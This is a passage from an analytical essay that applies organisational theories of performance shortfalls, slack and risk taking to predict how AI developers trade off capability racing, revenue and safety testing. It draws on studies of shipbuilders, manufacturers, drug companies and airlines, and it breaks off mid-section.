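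The safety margin lies between those two decisions, so a shortfall could shorten testing without changing the research budget. An outsider who watched only spending would miss this. Separating the decisions would also explain how companies respond quickly to a rival, because a company with finished systems in reserve only has to decide to release one. Google's return to first place within a day in November 2024 may be an example.

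The comparison with ships has limits because, for an AI developer, training a model can be a bigger financial gamble than releasing it. Willingness to take risks should then affect the decision to train as well as the decision to release. Releases also differ in whether they can be undone, since a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but cannot recall open weights once people have downloaded them.

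Building computing capacity is another separate decision. *Investment and the behavioral theory of the firm* (Greve, 2003) applies the same reasoning to shipbuilders' production assets. Managers search after a shortfall or when they have spare resources, and a shortfall also makes them more willing to take risks. The nearest equivalent in AI is a new data center, which is harder to shelve than a model if demand is lower than expected.

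### American and Taiwanese manufacturers

A company may respond less to a bad year if it expects the next one to be good. Chen (2008) tested this in *Determinants of Firms' Backward- and Forward-Looking R&D Search Behavior*, using the research spending of American manufacturers from 1980 to 2001. Past performance against the target and expected performance affected spending both separately and in combination. Firms that had fallen short searched even more when they expected to miss the target again, and less when they expected to exceed it.

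Two AI developers that are seven points behind the leader could therefore act differently. One has a much stronger model in training and expects to catch up within two months, so it carries on as before, while the other has no such model and starts looking for alternatives. A researcher who has only their published scores would see the same shortfall in both cases and record that the second developer responded and the first failed to.

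An optimizing firm would also look ahead, so that half of Chen's result does not favor either theory. The other half supports the behavioral theory, because past results still mattered after the analysis accounted for expected ones. Even this isn't conclusive, since a bad year may contain information about the future that Chen's measure of expectations missed. *Firms' technological search behaviors*, a dissertation that used research spending from the same industry and years, found that uncertainty made firms rely more on past results than on forecasts. AI developers are very uncertain about what a new training run will produce, so this evidence suggests that their latest ranking should influence them strongly.

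Lu and Fang studied 274 electronics companies on the Taiwan Stock Exchange, using 4,682 half-yearly observations from between 1999 and 2008. They measured performance by return on assets (profit as a percentage of a firm's assets) and set targets using the switching rule that Bromiley and Harris tested. The outcome was research spending per employee. The table below converts their full model's estimates into percentages of the average firm's spending.

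| Change in the firm's situation | Change in research spending per employee |
|---|---|
| Return on assets one point further below the target | +3% |
| Return on assets one point further above the target | +0.7% |
| Reserve funds (unabsorbed slack) higher by one standard deviation | +7% |
| Inventory higher by a tenth of sales (absorbed slack) | −9% |

A firm five points below its target would spend about 15% more than average, other things being equal. Firms close to bankruptcy spent less.

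Greve had found that absorbed slack raised research spending, so the two studies disagree about the direction of the effect. Lu and Fang argue that Taiwanese manufacturers competed on efficiency. A company with too many staff might cut its research budget before laying anyone off, and one with underused machines would use them to fill orders, leaving no room for experiments. Inventory may also be a poor measure of slack. Electronics lose value quickly, and unsold stock may reflect weak demand. In that case the negative figure shows how firms respond to falling sales and is weak evidence about the effect of spare resources.

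Lu and Fang also compared independent firms with members of business groups, which are legally separate companies under common control. Reserve funds raised research spending in group members but had no significant effect in independent firms. They argue that a group can move money and staff to a member that needs them, so the member can use its own reserves to experiment. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory are in a somewhat similar position because they are part of large, profitable companies, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on outside investors.

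Lu and Fang also conclude that only group members spend more on research when they are above their targets. This is doubtful because the full model's estimates are 2.2 for group members and 1.1 for independent firms, and the difference between them is smaller than its margin of error.

### Cutting costs instead

A firm that has missed a profit target can also close the gap by spending less. Bromiley and Washburn (2011), in *Cost reduction vs innovative search in R&D*, point out that Cyert and March predicted such a firm would search for ways to raise performance, and that most researchers had assumed this meant innovating or taking risks. When Bromiley and Washburn used data on research spending to compare cost cutting with innovative search, the results mostly supported cost cutting. The better a firm did relative to comparable firms, the more it spent on research, whether it was below the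 target or above it.

Suppose a firm has assets of $2 billion and a profit of $100 million after spending $50 million on research. Its return on assets is 5%, so if its target is 6%, it needs another $20 million of profit. A new product might add that much three years from now. Cutting the research budget from $50 million to $30 million would add it this year, because accounting rules generally treat research as a current expense. The cut is also close to the symptom, which is low profit, so it fits Cyert and March's account of where firms look for solutions at least as well as a bold research program does.

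Some studies may have found more research after a shortfall partly because they measured research as a share of sales. If research spending stays at $50 million while sales fall from $1 billion to $900 million, research rises from 5% to 5.6% of sales. Lu and Fang avoided this by dividing research spending by the number of employees, but that ratio can rise in the same way if a struggling firm lays people off.

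Kuusela, Keil and Maula (2017) found that financial slack made firms more likely to respond to a shortfall with acquisitions, which use up resources, and less likely to respond with divestments, which free them. A company may therefore need both a shortfall and spare money before it responds by spending.

The kind of target probably also matters. Cutting research improves this year's profit but cannot improve a model's place on a leaderboard. An AI developer that falls behind on capability has to put more computing power or better ideas into its models, while one that misses a sales or profit target can raise prices or cancel projects. OpenAI has had targets of both kinds, and under the theory it could expand one line of research while cutting another. Bromiley and Washburn's result is therefore a serious problem for the general claim that shortfalls lead to more research, but less of a problem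 for the narrower claim that a developer will do more research in response to a bad ranking.

### How large the effect is

Verver, van Zelst and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback – Organizational Responsiveness Relationship*, combined 263 estimates from 156 studies. The average correlation between firms' performance and their response ranged from −0.106 to 0.055, on a scale from −1 to 1, depending on the kind of feedback, response and firm. A negative correlation means that firms respond more as their performance falls.

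These correlations are small. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one variable that goes with variation in the other. For −0.106, 1.1% of the variation in what firms did went with their performance against the target. For 0.055, the share is 0.3%. If the distributions are bell-shaped, a correlation of −0.106 means that about 53 in 100 firms in the worse-performing half would respond more than the typical firm, compared with about 47 in 100 in the better-performing half.

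A weak average correlation can hide strong responses in different directions. If half of the firms below their targets raised research spending and the other half cut it by the same amount, the correlation would be zero, even though every firm had reacted. Blettner and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.084 for firms below their peers, but the true correlation seemed to range from about −0.34 to 0.17 across settings. Some firms therefore respond quite strongly to a shortfall, while others do the opposite of what the theory predicts. Measuring the wrong target also weakens the correlation.

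Their results are least certain for comparisons with top performers, which are the comparisons AI developers seem to make. The average for firms below that group was −0.001, based on only seven estimates. The margin of error runs from about −0.11 to 0.10, so the result is compatible with no response or with the usual one. Blettner and colleagues suggest that the best firms may be too far ahead of an ordinary company, or too different from it, for it to measure itself against them. That reasoning applies poorly to frontier developers, who sell similar products and were often only a few points apart in 2026. For firms above even the top performers, the average was 0.104, which would mean that leaders respond more as they pull away, but this is based on only three estimates.

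Kotiloglu and colleagues (2021), in *Organizational responses to performance feedback*, reviewed 113 studies and concluded that the conflicting findings could largely be reconciled. The effect of performance feedback varied with whether the firm was above or below its target, the kind of action studied and the context. This explanation is reasonable, but each new condition that helps the theory fit past studies also makes it harder to predict what a particular company will do.

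*Unfinished business* found an average response of −0.076 below the target across its 205 studies and no significant average response above it. The paper then sorted the results above the target by sign and reported that firms increase their responses in one group (0.087) and decrease them in the other (−0.077). Sorting by sign guarantees such a split, so the result does little to explain why firms differ. The paper also found weaker responses to a shortfall in studies that accounted for managers' time in the job (−0.059, compared with −0.110 in the rest). It attributes this difference to overconfidence, but it compared studies with and without this variable rather than experienced and inexperienced managers, and the two sets of studies may differ in other ways.

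A researcher needs about 780 observations for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1. If six AI developers each released five major models a year, collecting that many would take 26 years.

### Whether AI developers have slack

AI companies' spending looks like a sign of enormous slack. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) gives planned capital spending for the year as about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Google's parent Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. Together, the four plan to spend up to $740 billion. Tom's Hardware put their 2025 total at about $410 billion.

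Slack is what remains after a firm has met its needs, so money already promised to builders and chipmakers is not slack. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reported that the boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning that they invested more cash than their operations generated. The commitments include leases of up to 30 years. Both companies may still have large reserves, but in 2026 they were using up unabsorbed slack faster than they were producing it.

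Developers can also borrow. According to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026), the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The ability to borrow works like slack as long as lenders are willing, but it is less dependable than cash in the bank because lenders may withdraw just when results disappoint. A developer could then face a shortfall and lose its spare resources at the same time, which on Kuusela and colleagues' evidence would push it toward saving.

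OpenAI's position is tighter. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) put the company's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter at $10.9 billion. If that loss were all cash, a reserve of $60 billion would last five and a half quarters. The company would need most of that reserve to keep going, and only the rest would count as slack. The amount of slack depends on how many quarters its managers think they must cover, so two people looking at the same accounts could disagree about whether OpenAI has any.

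Computing capacity is scarce in a different way, because no company can buy it instantly at any price. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The International Energy Agency said in November 2026 that grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment were holding back new data centers.

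A company with plenty of money but a limited supply of chips has slack for some purposes and little for others. Suppose a developer has $20 billion to spare and 100 units of computing capacity. Customers use 60 units and planned research uses 35, which leaves 5. If an experiment costs $200 million and uses two units, the company has enough money for 100 experiments but enough chips for only two. It therefore has hardly any slack for developing models this year, but a great deal for hiring researchers, buying a smaller company or ordering chips for next year. The usual accounting measures of slack, such as reserve funds, would include the spare money but miss the shortage of chips.

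Rationing should also change the kind of search a developer does. If every team wants more chips than it can have, managers need a reason to favor one team over another, and a visible shortfall is a persuasive reason. Experiments that address no current problem will tend to lose out. A developer could then do mostly problemistic search even while holding billions in cash, and the curiosity-driven work that slack normally supports would be limited to experiments that need few chips.

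Absorbed slack may be easier to recover in AI than in shipbuilding or electronics. Lu and Fang note that laying off excess staff takes months and causes conflict. Moving chips from a low-priority project to an urgent one can be mostly a matter of scheduling, at least when the same hardware suits both. A company facing a shortfall can therefore free capacity quickly, although someone inside the company loses it.

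Scarce computing power could reverse the usual link between success and slack. A successful manufacturer builds up cash it can use to experiment, whereas a successful AI developer attracts users whose requests occupy its chips. If a leader and a laggard each have 100 units of computing power and plan to use 15 for research, but customers use 80 of the leader's units and 50 of the laggard's, the leader has 5 units free and the laggard has 35. The laggard would then have both a performance shortfall and the spare capacity to respond to it. This advantage may not last, because the leader's customers also pay for its next chips, and a laggard short of money might rent out its free capacity.

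## Whether a shortfall makes a firm take more risk

A developer that has fallen behind can use spare computing capacity for a gamble, but it may use it for another careful version of its current model instead. Whether a shortfall makes it take more risk depends partly on which kind of risk we mean. There are at least three kinds, and a developer can take on more of one while reducing another.

### Three kinds of risk

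Outcome variance is how widely a project's possible results spread around their average. Suppose a developer's usual training method will add 3 points to its score, while an untested method is equally likely to add 6 points or nothing. The average gain is the same, but the untested method has higher outcome variance. If the developer tries the untested method and a partner pays half the cost, the developer has chosen the more uncertain project but has less of its own money at stake.

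Exposure to financial ruin is the chance that losses will leave the firm unable to pay its bills. Even a predictable project can increase this exposure. For example, if a developer signs a 15-year lease on a data center to train a larger version of a model it understands well, it owes rent whether or not customers come.

A thinner safety margin is also a risk, but it can make a firm less likely to fail. A developer that drops six weeks of testing gains six weeks of sales, so it is less likely to run out of cash, at least if nothing goes badly wrong.

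Managers may not see the dropped testing as a gamble. In a 1987 article, March and Shapira reported that managers distinguish sharply between taking risks and gambling. Managers tend to believe they can control the risks they take. An executive who trusts the engineers to catch any serious fault after release could shorten the tests and sincerely believe that this was not gambling.

Researchers don't agree on what to measure either. Zhou, Hahn and Lehman (2022), in *Towards a Multi-Dimensional Perspective of Performance Feedback and Risk Taking*, found that studies define risk taking and aspirations differently, with some measuring aspirations against current performance and others against accumulated wealth. Many studies also count any large change as a risk, although a firm can change a great deal by copying something that already works. Kacperczyk, Beckman and Moliterno (2015), in *Disentangling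 Risk and Change*, treated risk and change as separate responses, using data on 3,225 American mutual funds. Most of the evidence on companies concerns research budgets and investment, which are somewhat related to outcome variance and ruin but have very little to do with safety margins.

### From a shortfall to a gamble

The argument that a shortfall leads to more risk has four steps. Managers treat a result below the target as a failure, and they believe they can repair it. They care more about repairing a failure than extending a success. The repair requires a riskier option than they would normally choose.

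The first step has decent support. March and Shapira found that managers' decisions depended heavily on which performance targets had their attention, and that managers were quite insensitive to probability estimates. Such a manager will notice a missed target more readily than a change in the odds.

The last step is weaker, because a firm doesn't always need to take more risk to close a shortfall. The developer with 64 points and a target of 68.2 can choose a safe project that will bring it to 67, or a risky one with a 30% chance of 72 and a 70% chance of 60. The risky project averages only 63.6, but the safe one is certain to miss the target, so managers who care only about reaching 68.2 will choose the risky one. If the target were 66, the same managers would choose the safe project because it would be certain to reach the target.

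A shortfall therefore encourages a firm to gamble when its safe options are too small to close the gap. This fits Cyert and March's theory, in which a firm tries nearby remedies first. A developer slightly behind its rivals may thus have no reason to gamble, so a moderately large shortfall is a better test of the theory than a small one.

### Threat rigidity

The second step, that managers believe they can repair the failure, can also be wrong, because they may see the shortfall as a danger to the firm. In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed that individuals, groups and organizations under threat take in information through fewer channels and leave decisions to fewer people. Both changes push them toward the response they have practiced most, a tendency called threat rigidity.

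At an AI developer, this could mean that a few executives take over decisions that research teams used to make, cancel side projects and put everything into a larger version of the current model. Outcomes would vary less because the company would stop trying unfamiliar methods, but it would not necessarily be more cautious in other ways. If the company knows best how to release models quickly, it would fall back on that habit with the next one. A worried safety researcher may also find it harder to reach the people who decide.

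The prediction depends on where people think the threat comes from and whether they expect to overcome it. According to Staw and colleagues, a group that blames an outside threat and expects to overcome it becomes more united and supports its leaders. If the group blames its own faults, or expects to lose, dissent grows and control loosens. Two laboratories with the same shortfall could react differently if one blames a rival's larger computing budget and the other blames its own research director.

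Staw and colleagues left room for cases where rigidity is not a mistake. A response that worked before may well work again when conditions change only gradually, but old habits make the danger worse when conditions change radically. A developer whose rival has simply trained a larger model may do well to train a larger one itself, but the same reaction would set it back if the rival had found a better method.

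The evidence behind the original article is uneven. Staw and colleagues reviewed earlier work rather than collecting new data, and much of their evidence on individuals dates from the 1940s and 1950s. More than four decades later, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, concluded that researchers had often strayed from the theory's assumptions and had done little to develop it. They called for more work on which threats make organizations rigid, which we would need to know to apply the theory to a laggard.

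A firm in trouble might also avoid risk because its managers fear losing more. Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, describe the psychologist Lola Lopes's argument that most decision makers have a strong need for security. When they fall short, they want both to improve and to avoid further losses, and the second desire is often stronger. These managers can think of bold options but reject them, whereas rigid managers don't think of any. Both would look equally cautious to outsiders, but new ideas would help only the rigid managers.

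### How prospect theory differs

Researchers often combine the behavioral theory with prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people choose between gambles. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, losses weigh more than equal gains, and each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Someone who must choose between losing $1 billion for certain and an even chance of losing $2 billion or nothing will tend to take the chance, because the second billion hurts less than the first. For gains, the same reasoning favors the certain option.

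Both theories predict more risk-taking below the reference point, but that point usually differs. In prospect theory it is normally the status quo, while Cyert and March's firm compares itself with its own past and with its rivals. Suppose a developer improves from 60 to 64 points while its rivals average 66. Prospect theory predicts caution because the developer has gained 4 points on the status quo, while the behavioral theory predicts a search, and perhaps a gamble, because it is still 2 points below its rivals.

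Prospect theory also concerns one person, who is typically given a short list of options with known odds, whereas a company has to find its options first. A research team has to propose an untested method, someone has to estimate what it might achieve, and a committee has to allocate computing chips to it. Managers who are willing to take a risk may never see one worth taking, and rigidity makes this more likely because they listen to fewer people.

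A threat is therefore not quite the same as a loss. In *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* (2001), Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber separated the aspects of threats that matter in threat rigidity from those that matter in prospect theory. They found that threats affected organizations' actions as earlier work had predicted, but opportunities did not. This is some reason to keep the two theories separate instead of treating every bad result as a loss in Kahneman and Tversky's sense.

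### The shifting-focus model

March and Shapira suggested a way to reconcile the prediction that a shortfall increases risk-taking with the prediction that it reduces it. In their shifting-focus model, which they set out formally in 1992, a decision maker pays attention to either the aspiration level or the survival point, but only one at a time. How much risk the decision maker takes depends on which reference point that is and how far away it is.

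The model treats the firm's resources as a random walk. Each period, the firm gains or loses a random amount, and its attitude to risk determines how large these gains and losses tend to be:

R(t + 1) = R(t) + s(t) × e(t)

R is the firm's resources, and e is a random number with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The firm chooses s, the standard deviation of its result. A larger s makes both large gains and large losses more likely without changing the average result.

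In the model, a firm that focuses on its survival point takes more risk as its resources grow, because it can absorb larger losses. A firm that focuses on its aspiration level takes a lot of risk when it is far below that level, less as it approaches, and very little just after passing it. As it moves further above the target, it takes more risk again, since even a sizable loss would leave it successful. A leader could therefore take more risk because it is far ahead.

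Two simple rules describe this pattern, where s is the standard deviation of the firm's results. When the firm focuses on its survival point, s is half the distance to that point. If results follow a bell curve, the firm then has about a 2% chance of failing in the next period. When the firm focuses on its aspiration level, s is the full distance to that level, so a firm below it has about a 16% chance of reaching it in the next period.

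Suppose a startup has resources of 70, an aspiration level of 100 and a survival point of 60. If its managers focus on survival, s is 5, and the startup is fairly safe but has almost no chance of reaching 100 in one period. If they focus on the aspiration level, s is 30, and the startup has a 16% chance of reaching 100 and a 37% chance of failing.

A model that allows both gambles predicts little until we know which point managers will focus on. Audia and Greve propose that managers focus on whichever point is closer, and that a large stock of resources lowers the survival point because the firm can endure more bad years. The table applies their proposal to the startup and to a division of a large company, which has the same target but fails only at 20.

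| Resources | Startup: attention and s | Division: attention and s |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | Target, 10 | Target, 10 |
| 85 | Target, 15 | Target, 15 |
| 75 | Survival, 7.5 | Target, 25 |
| 65 | Survival, 2.5 | Target, 35 |
| 50 | Has failed | Survival, 15 |

As its position worsens, the startup at first takes more risk, then abruptly takes less. The division keeps taking more risk for much longer before it too becomes cautious.

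Experiments support parts of the model. *Aspirations or survival* reports four randomized studies. In the first, people who focused on an aspiration level chose a risky option more often when they were below that level than when they were above it. In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, participants decided how much money to withdraw from a cash reserve that rose and fell at random, and large withdrawals could bankrupt them. When the most profitable policy carried a high risk of bankruptcy, participants kept too much cash in reserve, and the design ruled out ordinary risk aversion as the reason. Concern for survival can therefore make people more cautious than a profit maximizer would be.

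Attention may also be less stable for a laggard than for a leader. In *The Liability of Leading* (2012), Boyle and Shapira studied bets in a television quiz tournament. Leaders focused on their aspiration point, while followers shifted their attention between aspiration and survival. If AI developers are similar, a laggard's next bet will be hard to predict from its position alone. A fair test has to specify in advance which of the two a laggard will focus on, using a rule such as Audia and Greve's, just as it has to specify the target in advance.

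### Large and small shipbuilders

Audia and Greve tested their rule using 178 firm-years of data from 11 Japanese shipbuilders between 1974 and 1995. The risky decision they studied was expanding a factory. Shipbuilding machinery is specialized and hard to sell, demand fluctuates widely, and the firms guaranteed lifetime employment, so an expansion that went wrong could burden a firm for years. The study therefore comes closest to measuring exposure to financial ruin.

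The smallest firm in Audia and Greve's study had 538 employees and the largest, Mitsubishi, had 78,104. When performance fell further below a firm's own past level, small firms expanded less. Large firms expanded more when the drop was in return on equity, which is profit as a percentage of the owners' capital. When the drop was in return on assets, large firms bought more machinery, but their overall expansion did not change significantly.

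By the study's estimates, if return on equity fell another 10 percentage points below the historical target, the smallest firm would end the year with about 7% less machinery than otherwise, and the largest with about 31% more. The effect changes from negative to positive at about 1,600 employees for machinery but about 6,600 for overall factory expansion, so the exact size at which it reverses is unclear.

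When firms of all sizes were analyzed together, a shortfall had no significant effect on machinery and reduced overall expansion, so the average did not show how large firms responded. Audia and Greve found only six earlier studies that showed an effect on risk taking by firms below their target. Four showed more risk taking and two showed less.

The result for small firms held after Audia and Greve accounted for operating cash flow, which suggests that the firms' caution did not simply reflect a lack of cash. They also found that expansion strained small firms' finances more, raising their debts and the share of cash that went to interest. This supports their explanation, but it also suggests that an optimizing small firm would have been cautious, so the caution alone is weak evidence for the behavioral theory.

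With only 11 firms, the effect of size is hard to separate from the other differences between Mitsubishi and a small shipyard. Larger firms were also much more diversified (the correlation was 0.77). Audia and Greve accounted for the direct effect of diversification on growth, but not for the possibility that diversified firms respond differently to a shortfall. A large firm with several businesses may take more risk in shipbuilding because its other businesses can cover the losses. For AI developers, the two explanations lead to much the same prediction, since Google is both large and diversified.

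A more serious problem for the comparison with AI is that the effects appeared only when firms fell short of their own past performance. Performing below the average of other shipbuilders had no significant effect on expansion. Audia and Greve suggest that managers saw their shipyards as too different from one another to compare. They note that rivals' results had strong effects among radio stations, which are more alike. AI developers are probably closer to radio stations in this respect.

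Even among radio stations, a shortfall did not make the riskiest format changes more likely. Audia and Greve also report that in Greve's earlier shipbuilding study, low performance raised research spending but did not affect the launch of innovations, which is riskier. Lu and Fang's summary of the same study conflicts with this account, but Greve presumably knows his own results better. Both findings suggest that a shortfall may encourage moderate risks but not extreme ones.

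### Chinese manufacturers and how long a shortfall lasts

If managers turn their attention to survival as performance worsens, research spending should first rise with the shortfall and then fall. Liu and colleagues found this inverted U among 1,296 Chinese manufacturers. Research spending as a share of sales peaked when return on assets was 18.7 percentage points below the target. Average spending was 4.4% of sales, and spending at the peak was only about 0.26 percentage points higher than at a firm exactly on target.

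Most of the firms were far from the peak. The average shortfall was 1.7 points, counting firms at or above their targets as zero, so the falling side of the curve is based on a small number of very poor results. Liu and colleagues also left out companies that the stock exchange had marked as at risk of delisting, because they wanted firms in normal operation. This removed many of the firms closest to the survival point, where the model's prediction of caution matters most.

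Their more original finding is that the inverted U turned into an ordinary U when a shortfall had lasted more than about 3.6 years. The table shows the differences in research spending that their estimates imply, in percentage points of sales compared with a firm on target.

| Shortfall in return on assets | After one year | After six years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| 30 points | −0.5 | +0.9 |

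A firm that has been moderately behind for six years spends less on research, perhaps because earlier research didn't help and cutting the budget at least improves the accounts. A firm that has been far behind for that long spends more, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a last attempt to survive when further savings could no longer rescue it.

This is plausible, but there are other explanations. Six very bad years may have reduced sales, which raises research as a share of sales. The data also include only firms that were still listed, and owners or the state may have kept companies alive because they had an important research program. The shortfall also explains little of the variation in research spending within firms. Adding its size and duration to the model raised the share explained from 5.0% to 5.2%, and letting the effect of its size change over time raised it to 6.4%.

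Research spending is also an imperfect measure of risk-taking. A developer can double its budget by repeating a familiar training run with more chips, or keep its budget the same and try something unlikely to work. Liu and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence of whether firms keep trying to fix a problem than of how risky their attempts are.

### A large company's division and a startup

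These studies suggest that a well-funded division of a large company will respond to a shortfall with bigger bets, because it is far from its survival point. Google DeepMind, for example, could lose money on an untested method and rely on its parent to cover the loss. Its results could become much more variable with little effect on the parent's chance of bankruptcy. However, Audia and Greve found that large firms expanded less at any given level of performance, which they attribute to slow communication and the need for many approvals, so a division may be willing to take a risk but slow to act.

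The division's managers may also worry about their own survival. A parent company that can absorb the losses can still replace them, cut the division's supply of chips or merge it with another team. Managers who expect this after one more bad release could behave like the managers of a small shipyard, even though the parent has plenty of money.

Audia and Greve's results suggest that a startup that depends on its next funding round would be cautious, postponing a new data center, holding on to cash and improving its existing model. Research on new firms suggests the opposite. In *Variable risk preferences in new firm growth and survival*, Wennberg, Delmar and McKelvie (2016) followed 14,760 Swedish professional services firms for up to eight years. Founders whose firms were in danger were more likely to try to grow than to close, especially as the firms got older. Larger ventures in danger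 were less likely to close but also less likely to seek growth.

Most of these ventures had started with fewer than two employees, and hiring another consultant is a much smaller commitment than training a frontier model. But the ventures show that a threat to survival doesn't always make a young firm more cautious. The effect of firm size also needs careful interpretation, because a startup with thousands of employees can be close to failure if it spends heavily, and a small one with patient investors can be fairly safe.

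Whether a shortfall makes a startup take more risk could depend on what its investors want. Suppose a startup has cash for nine months, and investors will provide more only if its next model ranks in the top three. Its safe plan will put the model fifth, while a long shot has a 25% chance of reaching the top three. Cutting costs would make the cash last twelve months, but the safe plan would still end in failure. Third place is then both the startup's aspiration level and its survival point, and only the long shot can reach it. An optimizing firm would also gamble here. If the investors cared more about steady sales and lower costs, they would fund the safe plan, and the startup would have good reason to be cautious.

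The length of the shortfall should matter more for the division than for the startup. A startup whose investors are losing patience may not last 3.6 years, but a rich parent can support a lagging division for that long. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that by then the division would have a smaller research budget if its shortfall is moderate and a larger one if it is severe. It is unclear whether managers in AI would count years or disappointing models. If they count models, they could reach the same stage much sooner.

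The division and the startup could make different research bets and still both cut back on safety testing. A division trying to regain first place can get its new model onto the leaderboard sooner by testing it for less time. A startup trying to save cash can do the same to start selling sooner. The startup would look cautious in its accounts, with lower spending and no unproven projects, while releasing a model it had barely checked. Fear of an accident would discourage both from cutting tests, perhaps the startup more strongly, since it might not survive the lawsuits.

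## Speed, revenue and safety as separate goals inside one firm

Some people in a company fear an accident more than others do. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he thought that it and OpenAI were racing to build systems that people might be unable to control. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, but he thought the company was trying its best. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported both statements. Other people at Anthropic were preparing to sell its shares to the public and needed to show growing sales.

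### A coalition without an exchange rate

In Cyert and March's account, a firm is a coalition whose members never have to agree on its goals. The product managers might have a release date as their target, the investors a sales figure and the safety team a maximum failure rate on safety tests, and nobody works out how many dollars of sales a lower failure rate is worth. Managers deal with whichever target is at risk, so two goals can conflict for years without anyone having to choose between them. When spare resources run short, the conflicts turn into open disputes, as they did inside Google over computing capacity.

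A single decision maker would need an exchange rate between speed and safety, and economic models of that tradeoff usually include one. Suppose each week of testing costs a developer $100 million in delayed sales. The first week prevents $400 million of expected accident losses, the second $200 million, the third $120 million and the fourth $60 million. Someone who counts a dollar of accident losses the same as a dollar of sales would test for three weeks, even after a bad quarter.

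In the coalition, the safety team needs four weeks of testing to reach its target and the product managers can wait five, so the company tests for four. When the company then misses its sales target, managers focus on sales and cut testing to two weeks. Some months later, one of its models causes a public accident, so managers focus on safety and give the next model eight weeks. When they cut testing, they treated a third week as worth less than $100 million, but when they extended it, they treated an eighth week as worth more than that.

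An outsider should look for this reversal, but the cut in testing after the bad quarter is stronger evidence against optimizing than the longer testing after an accident. An optimizer would also test for longer after an accident, because the accident suggests that its tests miss more than it had thought. Weak sales don't make a model any safer, so an optimizer would cut testing after a bad quarter only if it now needed the cash more urgently.

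### Rules for conflicting results

Researchers have proposed several rules for what managers do when they meet one target and miss another. In Cyert and March's account, managers attend to the goal they are missing, and if they are missing several, they start with the most important one. Most later researchers assume that the most important goal is profit or something close to it, like market share. Another proposal is that managers who fear for the firm's existence put the goal they associate with survival first, whatever its usual rank. A third proposal is that managers want to look competent, so they practice what psychologists call self-enhancement, giving more weight to the goal they have met and playing down the one they have missed.

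The rules make different predictions for an AI developer.

| Results | Failing goal first | Survival goal first | Self-enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind on capability, safety target met | Improve capability | Improve capability, if falling behind could ruin the firm | Point to the safety record and change little |
| Ahead on capability, safety target missed | Improve safety | Improve safety, especially if money is short | Point to the ranking and change little |
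| Both targets missed | Start with the more important goal, usually the commercial one | Start with whichever failure could ruin the firm | No good result to point to, so search |

### Profit and safety at airlines

Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve tested the survival rule on airlines in *Safe or Profitable?* (2019). They combined data on passenger fleets worldwide with records of accidents that left an aircraft permanently unfit to fly, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*. After a crash, an airline can replace aircraft of models it considers less safe, but it may have to sell them at a discount and buy others at a premium. One might expect profitable airlines to replace the most aircraft, since they can best afford to.

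Among airlines with better than average safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55% after such an accident, compared with 29% for those with high profits. An airline that would normally have sold 20 aircraft would sell 31 if its profits were low and 26 if they were high, a difference of about 20%. Among airlines with worse than average safety records, those with low profits were 50% more likely to sell than those with high profits. Low profits therefore made more difference when the safety record was also poor, as the survival rule predicts.

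A struggling airline may also sell aircraft because it needs the cash or has lost passengers after the crash. Less profitable airlines were more inclined to sell when press coverage of their aircraft was at its worst, which fits a concern for reputation. But an optimizing airline close to bankruptcy would also worry about its reputation, since it could not survive a scandal. The study is better evidence against the common belief that companies short of money neglect safety than for one theory of the firm over another.

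The belief that low profits make companies less safe may still be right about the lower levels of a company. In INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious than highly profitable ones*, Greve points out that top managers decide on aircraft sales and know what another accident would do to the firm. Managers further down, who are told to save money and aren't responsible for the firm's survival, may cut costs in ways that make flying slightly less safe. Gaba and Greve accept that airlines' safety records tend to get worse when profits are low. Similarly, an AI developer's executives could hold back a dangerous model while a team several levels below them drops a test to meet a deadline.

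Peter Madsen's study of accidents at 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 also builds on the behavioral theory. The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012) reports that the risk of an accident was highest when an airline was close to its financial target and fell as it moved away in either direction. Accidents are rare, but BYU News reports that Madsen found the same pattern in 5,829 less serious incidents.

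One explanation is that cutting safety testing can make up only a small sales shortfall. Suppose a developer has a quarterly sales target of $10 billion and gains $100 million in sales for each week of testing it drops. If it expects to sell $9.9 billion, dropping one week is enough. If it expects to sell $7 billion, dropping eight weeks adds risk and still leaves it $2.2 billion short. Unlike a research gamble, cutting tests is therefore most tempting when the shortfall is small. The research plans of a developer slightly behind its target could look harmless even though that developer is the most likely to rush its tests.

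### Good news on a lesser goal

Keil and colleagues tested self-enhancement in a study of 98 drug companies from 1993 to 2021, with 2,370 yearly observations. The companies' main goal was to get drug candidates through late trials, which test whether a drug works. Their secondary goal was to get candidates through early trials, which focus on whether a drug is safe. Competitors' results made up 90% of each target.

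Keil and colleagues then counted two kinds of new project: drug candidates for a type of disease in which the company had run no trials for five years, and candidates the company had bought or licensed from outside. The average company started 0.97 of the first kind and 0.36 of the second a year. The table shows how these numbers changed when late-trial results fell one standard deviation below the target.

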